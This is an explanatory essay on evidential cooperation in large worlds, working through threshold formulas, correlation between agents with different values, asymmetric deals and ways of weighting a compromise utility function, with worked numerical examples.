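Here *a* is her average influence over civilisations, weighted by how much their values overlap with hers, and *b* is her average influence weighted by how much they don't. If every civilisation shared either all of her values or none of them, *a* would be her average influence over those that shared her values and *b* her average influence over those that didn't.

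The average overlap is *f*, so Σ v(i) = Nf and Σ (1 − v(i)) = N(1 − f). It follows that Σ c(i)v(i) = aNf and Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) = bN(1 − f). These two add up to Σ c(i), so the fraction becomes

(aNf + bN(1 − f)) / aNf = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Multiplying by *f* gives the new threshold for *x*:

f + (b/a) × (1 − f)

*f* is how much she would care about a random civilisation's values even without cooperation. Cooperation adds the rest, which applies only to the part of their values that she doesn't share.

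Finnveden guesses that *b*/*a* is about one-third, though he feels "pretty clueless" about it. The table combines that guess and some alternatives with his estimate that *f* is 18%.

| b/a | Threshold for x | Weight on others, compared with no ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1 × |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.5 × |
| 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 × |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.6 × |

Given his guess, she should give up 0.4 units for her own values to provide one unit for a random civilisation's values. Without ECL, she should give up no more than 0.18 units.

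In the last row, her own values have no priority. This matches an example calculation by Oesterheld, in which all the agents' decisions are perfectly correlated and their goals are unrelated. Each agent can produce a benefit for its own values or a benefit for each of *k* randomly chosen agents. It should help the others whenever *k* times the benefit to each is greater than the benefit to itself. If *k* is 1, it should choose the larger benefit, whoever receives it.

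Finnveden suspects that with more thought he would conclude that ECL makes broadly helpful interventions between 1.5 and 10 times as important, but he warns against taking the numbers too seriously. If our chooser has no more influence over agents with other values than over those who share hers, the multiplier can't exceed 1/*f*. It can then reach 10 only if *f* is 10% or less, which is lower than he estimates.

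A high multiplier also doesn't imply a high weight. Suppose someone's overlap with a random civilisation is 1%, and *b*/*a* is 0.1. ECL makes her give benefits to others about eleven times as much weight, but she still counts them at only 11% of benefits to her own values. Someone with an 18% overlap would give them more weight even without ECL. The range covers only how much ECL increases the importance of these interventions. He leaves open how important they were to begin with, so even a tenfold increase might not make them a priority.

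### Why the strength of the correlation cancels out

Only the ratio of *b* to *a* appears in the final formula. If all of our chooser's acausal influences were a thousand times weaker than she thought, *a* and *b* would shrink by the same factor and her threshold would stay the same.

This is surprising, because weak correlation matters between two people. Oesterheld considers two players who can each keep a small reward or give the other a larger one. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, a player who gives is only 60 percentage points more likely to receive the larger reward than one who keeps. Since she is certain to lose the small reward, giving is worthwhile only if the larger one is worth at least five-thirds as much.

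In a large universe, however, almost all the losses also come from other agents. When our chooser helps strangers, agents who share her values become more likely to help strangers too, and they then do less for those values. Weaker correlations reduce this loss as much as they reduce the benefit.

Chi and Aldred give an example with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share the chooser's values. She is neutral about the values of the rest. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value split evenly among everyone. Her choice raises the probability that another agent does the same by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Her values gain about $30 in total if she shares, compared with about $21 if she produces only what she values.

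Finnveden's formula gives the same result. Here *f* is 0.01 and *b*/*a* is one-half, so the threshold is about 0.5. She can produce $3 for everyone or $1 for herself, so *x* is one-third. This is below the threshold, so she should share.

Small changes to the example show which assumptions matter.

| Her influence on agents who share her values | Her influence on the others | Gain if she keeps | Gain if she shares |
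|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21 | $30 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $201 | $303 |
| 0.002 | 0.0001 | $21 | $3.60 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |

Making both influences ten times stronger hardly changes the comparison, but weakening only her influence on agents with other values reverses it. She should also keep the dollar in the last row, but only because a million agents are no longer enough to make her own dollar trivial. It makes up most of the $1.20. With a thousand times as many agents, in the same proportions, her own dollar would become trivial again, and she should share.

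### Who drops out of the calculation

Civilisations with purely local values don't affect the multiplier. They have no reason to take part in ECL, so c(i) is presumably zero for them and they add nothing to Σ c(i) or Σ c(i)v(i).

Local civilisations, which care only about their own planets, could still affect the threshold. Suppose we add one local civilisation for each of the others, and she shares no values with the ones we add. Her average overlap falls from 18% to 9%. The multiplier stays at 2.5, so her threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.23, because half of the benefits now go to civilisations that neither share her values nor correlate with her. Finnveden excludes local civilisations from his estimate of *f*, which is reasonable if the intervention can't reach them, and it would be hard to do anything for them from here.

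He initially leaves out civilisations run by misaligned AIs as well. He doubts that they greatly outnumber civilisations with evolved values, and he thinks the case for cooperating with them is weaker, so including them should at most double the value of helping distant civilisations. He is less sure about agents that are neither evolved nor built by evolved creatures. If most of the benefits went to these agents, the calculation would miss most of what matters.

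### Whether others face the same choice

Finnveden calls his assumption that other civilisations face an analogous choice "a bit shaky". His example is a civilisation deciding whether to put slightly more effort into aligning AI with its own values or into making AIs more cooperative with distant civilisations. Many civilisations that build AI might face this decision. He finds it reassuring that those that face nothing similar drop out of the calculation in the same way as the local ones. This is less reassuring if the remaining civilisations mostly share our values, since *b*/*a* would then be low.

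Even civilisations that face this decision will have different opportunities. Suppose our chooser can help a random civilisation by giving up 0.3 units of what she values, while most other civilisations would have to give up 0.6. If they all help only when they would give up less than 0.45, she helps and most of the others don't. Her helping is then poor evidence that they will help.

It makes more sense to treat the choice as one between rules. Suppose each civilisation helps others whenever its own *x* is below some level *t*, and her choice of *t* is evidence about theirs. Raising *t* slightly affects only civilisations whose *x* is close to *t*. When such a civilisation switches to helping others, she loses about t × v(i) and gains *f*. She should keep raising *t* until the expected losses equal the expected gains:

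t × Σ c(i)v(i) = f × Σ c(i)

This gives the same threshold as before, so she can use Finnveden's formula even if opportunities vary widely, as long as the variation is unrelated to a civilisation's values or to her influence over it. If civilisations that share her values tend to have an *x* close to the threshold, she should set a lower threshold, because more of the civilisations that switch will be giving up benefits she cares about.

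Chi and Aldred make the related suggestion that agents with very different options can still share one abstract decision, whether to commit to cooperating with others who make the same commitment. This seems plausible for agents who have thought about ECL, though it probably excludes many others who would have been willing to help.

Very rare values might be an exception. The draft *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* notes that a small enough group does better in the million-agent example by never sharing, because so little of the shared money reaches it. If its members realise this, their situation is no longer like everyone else's, and a larger group's decision to share is little evidence of what they will do. With the original numbers, this applies when fewer than about 1,000 agents hold a value. But the limit depends on the number of holders, not their share of the population.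 If one agent in a million holds R's values, a universe with a trillion agents contains a million of them, and they gain from sharing like everyone else.

The choice between C and R is also unusual in that our chooser sacrifices almost nothing by picking either one. She likes the two prospects equally little, so her *x* is close to zero, and even a small weight on other agents' values could decide the choice. But Finnveden's formula gives the weight of a civilisation picked at random. To use it for C and R, she would also need to know how to divide that weight between common and rare values.

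## How far our decisions track those of agents with other values

The amount of weight to divide depends on *b*/*a*, our chooser's influence over agents with other values relative to her influence over those who share hers. Finnveden guessed that this ratio is about one-third, based on little evidence. If it is actually zero, ECL gives her no reason to promote C over R, however many agents hold C's values.

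Suppose a donor gives to charity out of kindness and has never heard of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Her gift may be good evidence that kind people elsewhere give too, but she would have given anyway, so the evidence makes no difference to what she does. ECL can change her behaviour only where her decision depends on the argument for cooperating. She therefore needs to know how closely other agents' responses to that argument resemble hers, and whether the resemblance depends on having the same values.

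### The same argument for people with different values

If rationality and values are independent, as Oesterheld argued, agents with many different goals probably accept this kind of reasoning. But even agents who accept the same decision theory could respond quite differently to a particular argument, so their decisions might provide little evidence about ours.

Finnveden looks at two groups of people on Earth who care about the very long-term future. Upside-focused people want to create as much good as possible, while downside-focused people mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, typically suffering. He chose these groups because their values lead them to different priorities in practice, and because people in both have thought about ECL in similar ways.

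Suppose an upside-focused person gives up some of her own project to help reduce suffering. Her decision is evidence that distant upside-focused people will make similar sacrifices, which is bad for her values, and that distant downside-focused people will help the upside-focused, which is good for her values. If it is equally strong evidence of both, she should be about as willing to benefit the other group's values as her own.

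There is reason to think that the decisions of upside-focused and downside-focused readers track each other. If we swap the words "upside" and "downside" in the argument an upside-focused reader has just read, almost nothing else has to change. A downside-focused reader therefore has nearly the same argument to consider, and it is hard to see why her values would make her more or less likely to accept it.

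But Finnveden also gives a reason for doubt. Most of what our chooser knows about how people respond to ECL comes from watching other people, so her own decision gives her little new evidence about people in general. She may learn much more from it about people who are especially similar to her, and sharing her values may be part of being similar.

Suppose, for example, that she has seen 1,000 people hear the argument and 30 of them act on it. If she acts on it too, the proportion rises from 3.0% to 3.1%. Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 were very like her and one of those ten acted on it. With her included, the proportion in this group rises from 10% to 18%, a change more than eighty times as large. Many people like her could have other values if "like her" means sharing her curiosity and tolerance for strange arguments, but if it means wanting what she wants, she learns very little from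 her decision about people with other values.

The people like her don't have to be duplicates. Finnveden accepts that her decision is the strongest evidence about what people in exactly her position will decide, but they are so few that weaker evidence about a much larger group of agents matters more. He worries that most of this larger group might also share her values.

He is quite uncertain, but he thinks his decisions are somewhat weaker evidence about people with other values, though not hugely weaker. Given this uncertainty, he feels they are at least 10% as much evidence about those people as about people who share his values, so he should care at least 10% as much about the others' values as about his own. He reached this figure by judgment rather than calculation, and it makes little difference to his own priorities because he has some sympathy with both groups.

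### Whether similar agents want similar things

Jim is more pessimistic in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an essay he wrote in June 2023 and later posted with a warning that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views. He agrees that, in theory, everyone should cooperate with distant agents whose decisions correlate with their own. But to do this in practice, our chooser would have to know what those agents want, how common each of their value systems is, and how to help. If she gets this wrong, she sacrifices some of her own goals for nothing.

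She might assume that the agents who correlate with her are a representative sample of all the agents who accept evidential cooperation. Jim thinks this greatly underestimates what correlation requires. The agents must accept compatible decision theories, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions correlate, and have seen compatible evidence. He can easily imagine even two versions of the same person failing to meet these conditions. Someone's response to evidential cooperation might depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who explained it.

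He then imagines someone who has just had lunch and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Her opponent is either herself before lunch or a randomly chosen agent from elsewhere in the universe who accepts evidential cooperation but has no common origin with her. Almost everyone would expect her decision to correlate more with her earlier self's. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably have a common ancestor, because convergent evolution seldom produces such a close match. If decisions correlate mainly because of shared genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shape people's values, agents whose decisions correlate with hers will tend to share her values.

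Some of them may still have different values, but Jim doubts that even these agents are representative. They must have become similar to her in one of a few specific ways, and it would be surprising if every value system were equally common among agents who did. To find out which were common, she would need extremely accurate simulations, and he doubts that the gains from cooperation would justify running them. He therefore assumes by default that ECL should not change what she does, and he finds no argument strong enough to overturn this assumption.

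Jim's argument about moods is weaker than it looks. If a bad mood can break the correlation between our chooser and a stranger, it can also break her correlation with someone who shares her values. Both *a* and *b* then fall, but her threshold depends only on their ratio, so it may not change. Jim also assumes for simplicity that two decisions either correlate or don't, whereas Oesterheld's argument works with very small changes in probability.

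The part about origins does affect the ratio, but the comparison with biology is flawed. Two species on Earth can inherit a trait from a common ancestor, whereas agents in galaxies that have never had contact with ours can't have inherited anything from our ancestors. If one of them has genes and experiences like our chooser's, this is a coincidence or the result of similar conditions. An infinite universe would contain such near-copies of her, but they would presumably be very rare compared with agents who reached the same decision theory in some other way. The lunch example shows that her correlation with a near-copy is stronger, but not whether this makes up for how rare near-copies are.

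A similar origin also doesn't guarantee similar values. Upside-focused and downside-focused people may have grown up in the same town and read the same books. If a distant planet is similar enough to Earth to produce one group, it will probably produce some of the other.

Jim's argument is more convincing as a warning about whose values to help. Even if our chooser's decisions correlate with those of many agents who have other values, those values may be the ones that creatures with a history like hers tend to adopt. Most agents in the universe could hold C's values even if hardly any of the agents whose decisions resemble hers do.

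He considers DiGiovanni's essay a better statement of the same case. DiGiovanni's doubts concern humans and early AIs, though he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too. In a later comment, DiGiovanni wrote that the essay "basically holds up", with some disclaimers, but that he didn't consider the subject very important compared with others.

Another difficulty is that deciding to cooperate is much more abstract than deciding how. Chi and Aldred suggested that agents with very different options could all share the decision to commit to cooperation. But our chooser eventually has to do something specific, such as changing how a particular company trains a particular AI. The more specific her decision is, the fewer distant agents face a similar one. She could avoid this by adopting only a vague policy of being more helpful, but that might fall well short of the commitment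 that was supposed to correlate with theirs.

### A bet on strong correlation

If our chooser can't tell who is right, she might consider which possibility has higher stakes. Her decision matters far more if it correlates with the decisions of an enormous number of agents than if it correlates with those of only a few, so perhaps she should act as if the correlations are strong. Jim mentions a possible wager of this kind, citing Johannes Treutlein's work from 2018, but adds that Lukas Gloor, who has also written about ECL, raised objections to it that seemed compelling.

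One problem is that strong correlations may not extend to agents with different values. Suppose she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the broad one, her cooperating raises by 0.001 the probability that any agent who understands ECL will cooperate, whatever that agent's values. On the narrow one, it affects only agents who share her values. To find the *b*/*a* she should use, we average each kind of influence over the two hypotheses.

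| Influence on agents who share her values, if the narrow hypothesis is true | Average *a* | Average *b* | *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 0.0005 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.0505 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

In the last two rows, more is at stake under the narrow hypothesis, so a wager on high stakes favours her own values. These rows may well be the realistic ones, because if decisions correlate only between very similar agents, those correlations could be quite strong. The wager helps agents with different values only if we have some further reason to expect strong correlations with those agents.

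The second row also shows how someone might arrive at a figure like 10% without much confidence in the broad hypothesis. If her influence on agents who share her values is 0.001 on both hypotheses, *b*/*a* equals her credence in the broad one, so a 10% credence would give a ratio of 10%.

Jim notes that even if only a tiny fraction of her counterparts have different values, the gains from cooperating with them might be large in an enormous or infinite universe. But the losses from agents who share her values would grow in proportion.

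### Cooperation between agents in different positions

So far the agents have mostly faced mirror-image choices. In a large universe, our chooser's options may be nothing like a distant AI's, and then it is unclear what it would mean for both to do the same thing. Finnveden suggests in *Asymmetric ECL* that they could both follow the same *procedure*.

In this procedure, each agent looks for a joint policy, which assigns an action to every participant. Each participant must expect to do better by following the procedure than by pursuing her own values, given how much she thinks her decision influences the others. The policy should divide the gains fairly and leave no way to make one participant better off without making another worse off. It should also be natural enough that others would choose it independently. Since the procedure doesn't refer to any particular agent's situation, an agent's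 decision to follow it might be evidence that agents in very different situations will follow it too.

In his example with money, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob's part is to transfer *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1, and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. Both expect to gain if *t* is between $2 and $2.50. About $2.33 seems a natural amount to choose, because it gives them equal expected gains of about 17 cents.

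More generally, suppose that Alice gives up l(A) to provide Bob with g(B), and Bob gives up l(B) to provide Alice with g(A). Write c(A,B) for the influence that Alice thinks she has over Bob, and c(B,A) for the reverse. They both benefit if

c(A,B) × g(A) > l(A)

c(B,A) × g(B) > l(B)

If Bob can scale his contribution up or down, then g(A) and l(B) change in proportion. Some size of contribution will satisfy both conditions as long as

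c(A,B) × c(B,A) × [g(A) / l(B)] × [g(B) / l(A)] > 1

The terms in square brackets are each agent's leverage, meaning how much the other gains for each unit given up.

Finnveden uses another example to show what a large universe adds. Alice wants paperclips and can make paperclips for $6 each or staples for $1 each. Bob wants staples and can make either for $6 each. Alice can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is less than 1, so they can't make a deal.

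Now suppose that there are a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob. Each has an influence of 0.1 over every agent in the other group, but only 0.2 over the others in her own group. Almost all of the cost to Alice's values now comes from other paperclip makers who might also switch to staples, and her decision makes each of them only 20 percentage points more likely to do so. The condition becomes

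[c(A,B) × c(B,A)] / [c(A,A) × c(B,B)] × [g(A) / l(B)] × [g(B) / l(A)] > 1

where c(A,A) and c(B,B) are the influences within each group. The left side is now 0.01/0.04 × 6, or 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large, each Bob has to make between two and three paperclips for every six staples that each Alice makes.

The size of the groups affects the terms of such a deal, but not whether one exists. With ten Alices for every Bob, each Bob would have to make between 20 and 30 paperclips in return for six staples from each Alice. If he can't make that many, the Alices can offer fewer staples. The Alices and Bobs also don't have to agree on how many staples are worth one paperclip, because each agent weighs gains and losses only by her own values. This avoids the problem of finding a common scale, which made moral uncertainty so difficult.

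The formula also shows how useful a cooperative act has to be when correlation between the groups is weak. In the table, both groups have the same relative influence. The last column covers the case where the other side gives up one unit for every unit it provides.

| Influence on the other group, relative to one's own | Leverage needed if both sides have the same | Leverage needed if only one side has more than 1 |
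|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the correlation is 10%, Finnveden's minimum, agents with equal opportunities should cooperate only when the other side gains more than ten times what they lose. Few acts are that efficient, but the choice between C and R could be one of them, since our chooser loses almost nothing by picking either. Weak correlation is therefore less of an obstacle for her than for someone deciding how to spend a career, though it would still have to be above zero.

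These results assume that everyone knows how large the groups are and how strongly their members' decisions correlate, but the groups could easily disagree about both. As Finnveden points out, agents might take their own existence as evidence that agents like them are common. Each group would then overestimate its own numbers, which could prevent a deal that would have benefited both.

The procedure can also fail when two parties do better by excluding a third. In a simplified version of Finnveden's example, Ann and Ben each have a button that costs the person pressing it $1, costs Kim $1, and gives the other $3. If both press, Ann and Ben each gain $2 and Kim loses $2. Kim has a button that costs her $1 and gives each of them $1. If all three press, the total gain is $3, which is too little to give Ann and Ben $2 each without leaving Kim worse off than when she started. Finnveden expects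 Ann and Ben to cooperate without her. At best, Kim's helping them is evidence that they will pay her something, so that she loses perhaps $1.50 instead of $2. Holders of a rare value could be in her position if larger groups have little need of them.

### Correlation with AIs

C and R are AIs, and many of the distant agents who hold their values may be AIs too. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about distant misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens. The AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. Some of these AIs may also have no universe-wide values or no interest in ECL. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give the values of a random AI or a random alien species more than half as much priority as our own.

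Learning that an AI accepts evidential decision theory would establish only the first of Jim's three conditions. The AI might still process arguments very differently from a human. Language models learn from human writing, which could make their reasoning more like ours, but an AI built by aliens would presumably learn from alien writing.

If AIs are more likely than evolved creatures to use evidential reasoning, a person could have more influence over the average AI than over the average evolved agent. Finnveden expects this to do little for cooperation, because the AIs would also doubt that they had much influence over evolved creatures. Suppose she has twice as much influence over AIs as over evolved agents who share her values, while AIs have only a tenth as much influence over those evolved agents as over one another. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.2, so the two sides' leverages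 would have to multiply to more than five for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Timing could make the influence even more one-sided. An AI that controls a galaxy will probably know far more than we do about other civilisations. If it has already worked out how civilisations like ours behave, it can no longer influence what we do, like the player who heard from the postal worker. Our choice might still be evidence about the AI, because we don't know what it will do. But the AI would have nothing to gain from cooperating with us, unless it had committed to cooperating before it found out.

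Our chooser therefore needs to know how many agents hold C's values and what kinds of agents they are. Suppose 90% of them are misaligned AIs and the rest are evolved agents, and she has a tenth as much influence over each AI as over each evolved agent. As partners in cooperation, the whole group would then count for 19% as much as the same number of evolved agents.

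## How to weight value systems in a compromise

Even if the chooser's decisions correlate with those of many agents with other values, she still has to decide how much weight to give each value system. The agents whose help she hopes for also have to reach a similar answer without talking to her.

Oesterheld uses cake to illustrate the difficulty. Three people whose decisions correlate strongly can send one another cake but can't communicate. Vera likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, Stella likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and Eve likes both equally. Vera has one cake of each flavour, Stella has three vanilla cakes, and Eve has one strawberry cake. If a vanilla cake scores 2 points for Vera, a strawberry cake scores 4 for Stella, and every other combination scores 1, then Vera and Stella start with 3 points each and Eve starts with 1.

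All three would gain if Vera ended up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, Stella with one strawberry, and Eve with two vanilla, giving them 5, 4 and 2 points respectively. (Vera could then gain another point, without making Eve worse off, by swapping her strawberry cake for one of Eve's vanilla cakes.) But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, so when Vera sends Stella some strawberry cake, she can't tell how much vanilla to expect from people who think as she does.

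### Why a compromise is a weighted sum

Oesterheld's solution is a compromise utility function, a single measure of how good an outcome is for all the cooperating agents, which each of them maximises where she lives. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi determines its general form. The theorem assumes that each agent ranks gambles consistently enough for a utility function to represent her preferences, and that the compromise does too. It also assumes that if every agent likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. It follows that the compromise leads to the same choices as

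u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions and λ₁ to λₙ are weights of zero or more.

These assumptions are fairly modest, and they leave the weights open. An agent could give her own values a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 without violating any assumption. The theorem also provides no common unit for utility because, as with moral theories, preferences alone don't fix the scale of a utility function. Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying her weight by ten. Choosing a common scale for the utility functions (normalisation) therefore amounts to choosing the weights.

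The sum is easiest to maximise if each agent's utility adds up the value of what happens in different places, as a total utilitarian's does. Each agent can then maximise it locally without knowing what the others are doing. They can't do this if one of them wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because a proof here is worth nothing to her if another civilisation already has one.

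Agreeing on a compromise may not help much in such cases. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which 20 people each decide whether to answer a letter. If exactly five answer, each of those five wins a billion dollars. All 20 agree that five people should answer, but none of them can tell from this whether to be one of the five. If they can't communicate, their best strategy is for each to answer with a probability of one quarter, which wins the money only about 20% of the time.

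### Choosing the weights

Oesterheld concludes that the weights should be impartial, even though an agent might want to give her own values extra weight, because biased weights can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two agents each count the other's benefits at half their own, and each can give up 3 units to provide the other with 5. Each values those 5 units at only 2.5, so both keep the 3. If both gave, each would be 2 units better off. Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights are wasteful, but Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, later proved it for agents whose utilities add up across places and who can adjust their actions smoothly. Unless such agents all maximise the same weighted sum, they could make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

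Harsanyi favoured equal weights. People who didn't know which position they would occupy, or what they would want, would have some reason to count everyone equally. But the result of equal weighting depends on the units used to measure each person's preferences. With the points above, equal weights give Stella all the strawberry cake and Vera all the vanilla, leaving Eve with nothing. Multiplying Eve's points by five doesn't change what she prefers, but it gives her all six cakes.

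Range normalisation removes the arbitrary units by setting each agent's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would do better to refuse such a compromise. He imagines a beggar and a millionaire who want different things. If the compromise counts their preferences equally, the millionaire has to spend half her money on what the beggar wants. If she has $1,000,000 and the beggar has $100, she would give up $500,000 in return for $50 spent on what she wants.

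On Earth, a government could tax the millionaire without her consent, but nobody can enforce a compromise between distant galaxies. The beggar can't make up for this by accepting the rule himself, because the rule favours him and his decision is therefore poor evidence of what agents who stand to lose will decide. He can expect help only from agents who have their own reasons to take part.

Range normalisation can also fail between agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares overwhelmingly about an outcome that is rarely achievable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad and is indifferent within each group. A typical decision might change the first agent's utility by 0.01 and the second's by 0.1. The compromise then favours the second agent almost every time, and the first may have no reason to join.

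Variance normalisation treats such an agent better. It rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. If one agent values only one of 100 equally likely outcomes and another values 50 of them equally, the first agent's valued outcome counts about five times as much as each of the second's. Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, this is the only normalisation that gives every party the same voting power.

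However, equal voting power doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. Treutlein gives an example with two agents, whom we can call Dora and Leo. Dora can give up 1 unit to provide Leo with 3. Leo can't help Dora, but he has a spiteful option that would take 1 unit from him and 3 from her. Their utility functions have the same variance, so the compromise requires Dora to make the sacrifice, which leaves her worse off. Leo would never choose the spiteful option, but it increases the variance of Dora's utility and therefore reduces her weight. Without it, her normalised loss would exactly equal his normalised gain.

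This is a harsh test, since no deal could have benefited Dora. But variance normalisation also fails with the cakes, where all three people could gain. The table shows how many points each person would have under different rules, in the original units. The figures for variance normalisation are based on each cake being equally likely to go to any of the three.

| Rule | Vera | Stella | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
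| No compromise | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal weights, Eve's points multiplied by five | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Range normalisation | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Variance normalisation | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Equal gains, Eve's points multiplied by five | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Oesterheld suggests that the compromise should give everyone the same expected gain. This still requires a common unit, but a poor choice of unit does much less harm. Under equal gains, multiplying Eve's points by five leaves her about one point worse off, but still better off than without a compromise.

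He also points out that no fixed weights would reliably benefit all three people in this example. Maximising a weighted sum gives each flavour to whoever gets the most weighted value from it. With two flavours, at most two people get cake unless there is a tie, in which case the weights don't determine who gets it. He suspects that equal gains are achievable when small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the expected outcome. This condition seems likely to hold in a large universe, where agents face many different decisions.

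The right baseline for measuring the gains is also unclear. We could compare the compromise with a world in which nobody compromises, or with one in which only the agent in question stays out. An evidential decision theorist might prefer to compare what she expects if she cooperates with what she expects if she doesn't.

Giving every value system the same gain, however many agents hold it, can also weaken the incentive to join. Once one holder of a value has joined, another may add nothing to what that value receives. Oesterheld therefore thinks the gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes, which is how prevalence enters the compromise. He mentions the Shapley value as a possible model. It gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Under a rule like this, the millionaire would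 no longer lose by joining, and the beggar would still gain something.

### Fixing the weights before the facts are known

The gains an agent expects depend on what she knows, so the right weights may change as she learns more. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents and a remote-controlled cake maker. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will get two buttons and can press only one. The first button sends a cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents won't know which until the buttons arrive.

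Today their situations are symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. Under equal weights, whoever likes the machine's flavour more will get all the cake. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would have done better without a compromise. It would then seem more natural to give her utility twice the weight, so that both press the button that sends cake to the other person. The table assumes that the two flavours are equally likely.

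| Policy | Agent who likes the flavour less | Agent who likes it more | Average before they know the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps her cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| They set the weights tomorrow | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| They set the weights today | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Today, both agents would want to commit to equal weights, even though one of them will regret it. Updateless weights are those that agents would have chosen before learning the facts that lead to such regret. Oesterheld recommends them, but he doubts that our weights would change much once we had accounted for a few basic factors. Our chooser could learn that a compromise was bad for her values overall only if she had reliable knowledge of what agents throughout the universe can do.

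Lukas Gloor is more sceptical in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post about how cooperation might work in practice. (MSR is the older name for ECL.) He doubts that people could keep such a commitment once they learned they were on the losing side. He also doubts that anyone is ignorant enough to make it fairly, because even people who have thought little about the subject probably have some idea of whether their values would gain. If our chooser commits because she expects to win, her decision is poor evidence about agents who expect to lose, which was also the problem with the beggar. Gloor warns that this part of his post is probably confused in places, but the objection seems sound wherever agents can guess which side they will be on.

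### Bargaining over the outcome

Treutlein proposes choosing the outcome directly instead of choosing weights and accepting whatever outcome they produce. If no value system could do better under another outcome without some other value system doing worse, the chosen outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so this approach is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

He treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Nobody actually bargains, but agents who can't communicate need a focal point, meaning a solution that each can expect the others to find because it stands out. His candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the product-of-gains rule that Cotton-Barratt and Greaves adapted for moral uncertainty. Among the achievable outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, d, which is the outcome without a deal, it selects the one with the largest value of

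(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here x₁ is the first agent's utility from the deal and d₁ is her utility without one. Multiplying her utilities by five multiplies every product by five, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

In the cake example, the largest product comes from giving Vera about 2.4 vanilla cakes, Stella 1.7 strawberry cakes, and Eve the rest. They then have about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9 points. Everyone gains, and changing Eve's units doesn't change how the cakes are divided.

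Nash's solution also follows from a few plausible conditions. A solution should waste no possible gains, and it shouldn't depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility or on the agents' names. It should also stay the same if we fix what some agents receive and let the others bargain again over what is left. In ordinary bargaining theory, two people who take turns making offers also end up close to Nash's solution if each rejection carries a small chance of ending the talks.

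Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution to the main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most they could gain. Suppose two agents share one set of values, a third has another, and cooperating produces one extra unit to divide between the two sets. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to each set, while Nash gives two-thirds to the set with two holders, because it maximizes the product of the agents' gains and the gain to that set enters the product twice.

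As further evidence that Nash's solution is a focal point, he notes that Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers about it. He admits that this may be because Nash was famous and his solution came first. The solution's popularity among human economists is weak evidence about aliens, but its simplicity is somewhat better evidence, since any civilisation that does mathematics could think of multiplying the gains.

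The bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no deal. The obvious choice is the outcome in which everyone pursues only her own values, but a ruthless bargainer might threaten something worse to get a better deal. In one of Treutlein's games, two players would get 3 each without cooperating. One of them can threaten an action that would lower her own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. If they bargain from that threat, the victim ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 she would have had without bargaining. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, though he regards it as an open question which disagreement point is right.

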